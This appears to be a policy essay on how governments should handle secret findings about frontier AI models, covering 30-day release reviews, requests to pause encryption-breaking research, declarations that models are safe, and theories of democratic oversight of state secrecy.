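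### Delaying a model's release by 30 days

Officials cannot use the 30-day review under Executive Order 14409 to block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). A launch is delayed only if the developer holds the model back, though after June's restrictions a developer might think it unwise to refuse.

An official who wants to delay a model's release usually relies on an existence finding, for example that testers watched the model break into a protected network. The official must also judge that releasing the model would help attackers more than the models they can already use, which was the disputed point about Fable 5. During a delay, the developer loses up to a month of sales, and customers lose a month's use of the model, including those who would have used it to find weaknesses in their own systems. Because these losses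 are limited and defenders gain time to make repairs, one good report should usually justify one delay of 30 days.

Officials could still abuse this power. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an unsigned draft of the order had allowed 90 days. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials with a say in who gets early access could punish companies in conflict with the administration. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued to overturn the label.

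A developer therefore needs a way to appeal to someone outside the NSA and get a ruling within days, since a ruling after two months can't shorten a 30-day delay. It also needs to know what it is appealing against, but Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, warns that developers whose staff lack security clearances may not know the benchmark. The government could let each developer appoint a cleared expert to examine the results and argue its case, much as special advocates do in British courts.

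In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) suggests publishing the threshold and keeping the test methods secret. For decades, export-control officials published limits, such as the length of an encryption key, so that companies could work out their obligations, but classified their own methods of assessment. This approach would be harder to apply to an AI's hacking ability, because anyone can count the bits in a key, while a hacking score depends on the test. But even a rough public threshold, such as completing a certain kind of attack without human help, would give a developer something to dispute.

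### Asking companies to stop a line of research

When the administration asked AI companies to pause their work on breaking encryption, it had good reason to believe they were making fast progress. But L in the decision rule is the loss that acting would prevent, which can be much smaller than the danger. A pause prevents little harm if an adversary soon makes the same discovery.

Suppose the finding is certainly true, and there is a 60% chance that an adversary will reach the same result during the pause and do just as much damage. On average, the pause then prevents only 40% of the damage. If the full damage is 1.5 times the loss from pausing, the pause prevents damage equal to only 0.6 times that loss, and vouching for the mathematics cannot justify it. If the full damage is 20 times the loss from pausing, the pause prevents damage equal to eight times that loss, and officials should ask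 for one even if they are only 13% sure of the finding.

The decision may therefore depend less on cryptography than on how far foreign laboratories have got, which a cryptographer who has read the proof may know nothing about. OpenAI and Anthropic have a commercial interest in arguing that slowing research would not stop adversaries, but the argument could still be right. The administration also feared that China would steal the work. A pause would help, because nobody can steal a method that a company hasn't developed, but tighter security would also help and would probably cost less. According to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI*, the companies had restricted internal access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. When weighing a pause, officials should count only the protection it would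 add to such measures.

Companies lose research during a pause, and the public may also be harmed because it loses early warning of flaws that an adversary may already know about. A request to stop research, unlike a 30-day delay, has no built-in end date. Officials who make such a request should get independent reviews of both the mathematics and the intelligence about rivals. They should also narrowly define the work they want stopped, set a date when the request expires, and let the companies appeal.

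### Declaring a model safe to release

Declaring a model safe depends on an absence finding. The NSA doesn't formally declare models safe, but people may take a verdict that a model is not covered to mean that it is safe. The commerce secretary came close to declaring Fable 5 safe.

Here the official needs the probability of danger to be low. If releasing the model brings a benefit B, and causes a harm H if it has a dangerous ability, release is worthwhile when the probability that it has the ability is below B/H. If the harm would be 20 times the benefit, the limit is 5%. As in the earlier example, a clean result lowers a 30% chance to 18% if the tests would catch the ability half the time, and to 4% if they would catch it nine times in ten. The official should therefore release the model if it passes the better tests, but not if it passes only the weaker ones. An outsider who hears only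 that the model passed can't tell which tests the government used.

Repeating weak tests helps slowly. If several teams each had an even chance of catching the ability, and they missed it independently, three clean results would leave a 5.1% chance that the model has it, and a fourth would bring that below the limit. If the teams all used the same poor prompt, a hundred clean results would still leave a chance of about 18%. An agency could find out how good its testers are by sometimes giving them a model it knows has the ability, without telling them. It could publish how often they noticed and keep the questions secret.

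If the official wrongly calls a model safe, much of the harm falls on people whose systems attackers break into, and they had no part in the decision. Developers have no reason to appeal a finding that their model is safe, so an appeals process open only to them would correct only mistaken findings of danger. To catch models wrongly called safe, the government could give someone access to the tests and the job of arguing against release.

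Secret tests can support a narrower claim than "safe", for example that testers spent three weeks on certain kinds of attack and the model completed none. Readers can then see that the testing lasted only three weeks and did not cover the model's knowledge of biology.

### Who has the right to decide?

Even if the NSA's specialists were always right about the facts, someone would still have to decide how much weight to give a hospital's upgrade budget or a month without a new model. People burdened by a decision can reasonably want a say in it even when they accept the evidence.

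The political theorist Dennis Thompson argued in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999) that citizens can't hold officials to account without knowing what they do, but that some policies citizens would approve of work only in secret. According to Mokrosinska (2018), in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, Thompson thought that secrecy could be acceptable if it was necessary and if there was what he called "second order publicity about first order secrecy". The second condition requires officials to be open about the fact that they are hiding something and about the rules for doing so.

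Thompson and the philosopher Amy Gutmann had earlier distinguished shallow secrets from deep ones. A secret is shallow if the public knows it exists but not what it contains, and deep if the public doesn't know there is anything to ask about. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen 2010) similarly sorts government secrets by how many people know they exist.

The new encryption weaknesses became a shallow secret when the NSA issued its warning on 2 December. The classified benchmark is also a shallow secret, because the public order that created it provides for its secrecy. The request to pause research was a deep secret until journalists reported it. The testing framework is an odd case, since the public knows it exists but can't read its rules. In October, Conner (2026) still could not establish in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped developers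 from sharing models with other governments. If it does stop them, the NSA may be preventing Britain's AI Security Institute from checking its work.

Mokrosinska offers a reason to accept shallow secrets. People generally obey a democratic government's decisions because of who made them and how, even when they think a decision is wrong. If people can authorise officials to make decisions without approving each one themselves, they can also authorise some decisions whose details they never learn. But they must have set the limits, and someone must be able to check that officials stay within them. Deep secrets don't qualify, because a government can't bind people with a restriction that it never tells them about.

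### Can secret overseers reassure the public?

The usual way to check that officials stay within the limits is to let a few legislators or judges see the secrets. The political theorist Rahul Sagar explains in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007) why this can't fully reassure everyone else. Members of an ordinary committee know that any of them could tell the newspapers about wrongdoing they discover, but members of a secret committee can't. The public therefore can't distinguish a secret committee that found nothing wrong from one that ignored what it found. The overseers may also see very little. Senator Ron Wyden complained, "What do I know? I'm only on the Intelligence Committee," after he learned about a warrantless wiretapping programme from the press.

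Sagar developed the argument in his book *Secrets and Leaks* (2013). In a passage quoted by the Claremont Review of Books, he argued that if a small group in Congress had access to everything, people would suspect the group because its "own conduct as overseers is shielded from public view". Judges are not much better placed, because they lack the expertise to disagree with the executive about what would be harmful to reveal, and so usually defer to it. Manosevitz, who reviewed the book for a CIA journal, writes that Sagar found leakers and the press more effective than Congress or the courts at exposing questionable programmes.

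The pause request fits this account, because the public heard about it from reporters. But Sagar doesn't consider leaks a satisfactory solution. Leakers and journalists are unelected, and readers usually can't check an anonymous source any more than they can check an agency. Reports conflict about what the NSA asked for, which shows that the public may learn little for certain from a leak.

Mokrosinska replies that governments can design better committees. In Germany, the governing and opposition parties take turns chairing the committee that oversees the intelligence services. A small group could also have the power to pass information to a larger one, so its members would have to expect others to see their work. Sagar would answer that opposition members have their own political reasons to reveal or conceal information.

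Sagar's argument is more convincing about judgements of severity than about mathematics. He finds it hard to imagine a disinterested overseer of secret intelligence because so much of it is politically important. But whether a proof contains a gap is not a partisan question, so cryptographers from several countries could give an answer that people of all parties would have reason to believe. The cryptographers would be much less useful in deciding whether the danger justified a research pause. Sagar also argues only that secret overseers can't give people sufficient reason for trust. They can still give some reason, and a decision with a low threshold may not need more.

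### Secrecy as regulation

In 1997 a commission on government secrecy chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan proposed treating secrecy as a form of regulation. Its *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* says secrecy differs from other regulation because "the public cannot know the extent or the content of the regulation." A factory owner can read a pollution rule, but when the government privately asks companies to stop research, their customers, smaller competitors and university cryptographers can't read the request, even though it may affect them all.

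The commission wanted Congress to pass a law with several limits:

- Officials could classify information only if they could demonstrate a need to, and would have to weigh the benefit of disclosure against it.
- If there was significant doubt about the need, they would not classify it.
- Secrecy would lapse after ten years unless the agency certified again that the information needed protection.
- The government would publish its classification procedures and invite comments on them.
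- Officials could not use the law to withhold information from Congress.

Twenty years later, a witness told Congress that most of the commission's recommendations had never been carried out, according to testimony published by Unredacted. The commission's findings also show why a promise to publish later is not enough. It found more than 1.5 billion pages of government records that were over 25 years old and still classified, partly because few agencies had any incentive to open them.

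Ten years would be far too long for an AI benchmark, which may be out of date within months. But in August the government could have followed the commission's advice on procedures by publishing the unclassified framework and asking for comments, without revealing any test questions.

### Objections to setting conditions

An emergency sometimes leaves no time for a second team, an appeal or a public explanation, but this justifies going without them only for the first few days or weeks. Officials can act on one report, start the other checks at once and let the measure lapse if those checks fail. In *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026), the philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska argues that if officials may break a rule whenever the danger is great enough, they can use each new danger to argue for lowering the limit, until the limit no longer restrains them. She draws on David Owen's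 distinction between *justifying* an act, with reasons available beforehand, and *vindicating* it, when people look back and have no reason to regret it. A secret research pause that prevented a disaster might be vindicated, but only after people learned of it, and the officials would still have lacked the authority to impose it.

The decision rule is open to abuse, because an agency that claims a large enough L can justify acting on almost any rumour. If the loss from a catastrophe would be a million times the cost of a precaution, the threshold probability for acting is one in a million. The remedy is to make the agency apply the same reasoning to the risks of the precaution. A research pause, for example, might also lead to catastrophe if an adversary finds a flaw first and nobody has warned the defenders. The agency can usually publish its estimate of C, since the cost of a delay to a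 company or a hospital is rarely a military secret, and let the people who would bear that cost correct the figure.

Sagar's more difficult objection is that giving a reason for secrecy can reveal part of the secret. Explaining why one algorithm must stay unnamed might identify it. Officials can then fall back on phrases such as "sources and methods", which the Moynihan Commission thought agencies used too readily. Requiring officials to give a separate reason for each thing they withhold would partly answer the objection. In their joint statement, quoted in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws*, OpenAI and Anthropic said they were "not publishing our methods or exact discovery timelines." The reason for hiding the methods is obvious. Rivals might learn from the dates how quickly the models are improving, but the public would also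 learn how long it waited for a warning, so the companies ought to explain why they withheld the dates.

### Which conditions does each decision need?

These arguments support seven conditions, but not every decision needs all of them:

| Condition | Urging migration | Delaying a model by 30 days | Stopping research | Declaring a model safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A specific reason for secrecy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
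| An expiry date | For the secrecy, not the advice | Yes | Yes, with a new case for any renewal | Yes, and a new test if the model changes |
| A second independent team | Useful but not essential | Before any extension | Yes, for the mathematics and for the intelligence on rivals | Yes, with tests of its own |
| Reported dissent | To the officials who issue the advice | To whoever hears the appeal | To the officials who decide and whoever hears the appeal | To the public |
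| A stated scope | To owners | To the developer | To the companies, and in outline to the public | To the public |
| An appeal | Only if the advice becomes binding | Yes, within days | Yes | Yes, including someone who argues against release |
| Later publication | Once most owners have migrated | When the model is released | When the pause ends, unless the method is still dangerous | With the release |

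The second team is the most expensive condition, while reporting dissent costs almost nothing. A second team adds little to the migration decision, where one report already meets the threshold, but it could easily change a decision to stop research or release a model.

Kant proposed testing a policy by asking whether it could survive being made public, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such a hypothetical test may leave room for actual secrecy. Sagar doubts that officials can apply the test to themselves, because those convinced they are right will nearly always think their policy passes. Officials have more reason to be careful if they expect the file to be published and read later. An automatic date or event, such as the release of a model, is a better trigger for publication than the agency's own judgement about when to publish.

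The migration advice of December 2026 meets several of these conditions. The NSA disclosed it was withholding something, owners could still set their own pace, and the companies said the flaws did not affect the new standards. However, there is still no public date for revealing more. By contrast, the public doesn't know whether the request to pause research had an expiry date, whether a second team reviewed the case for it, or whether the companies could appeal.
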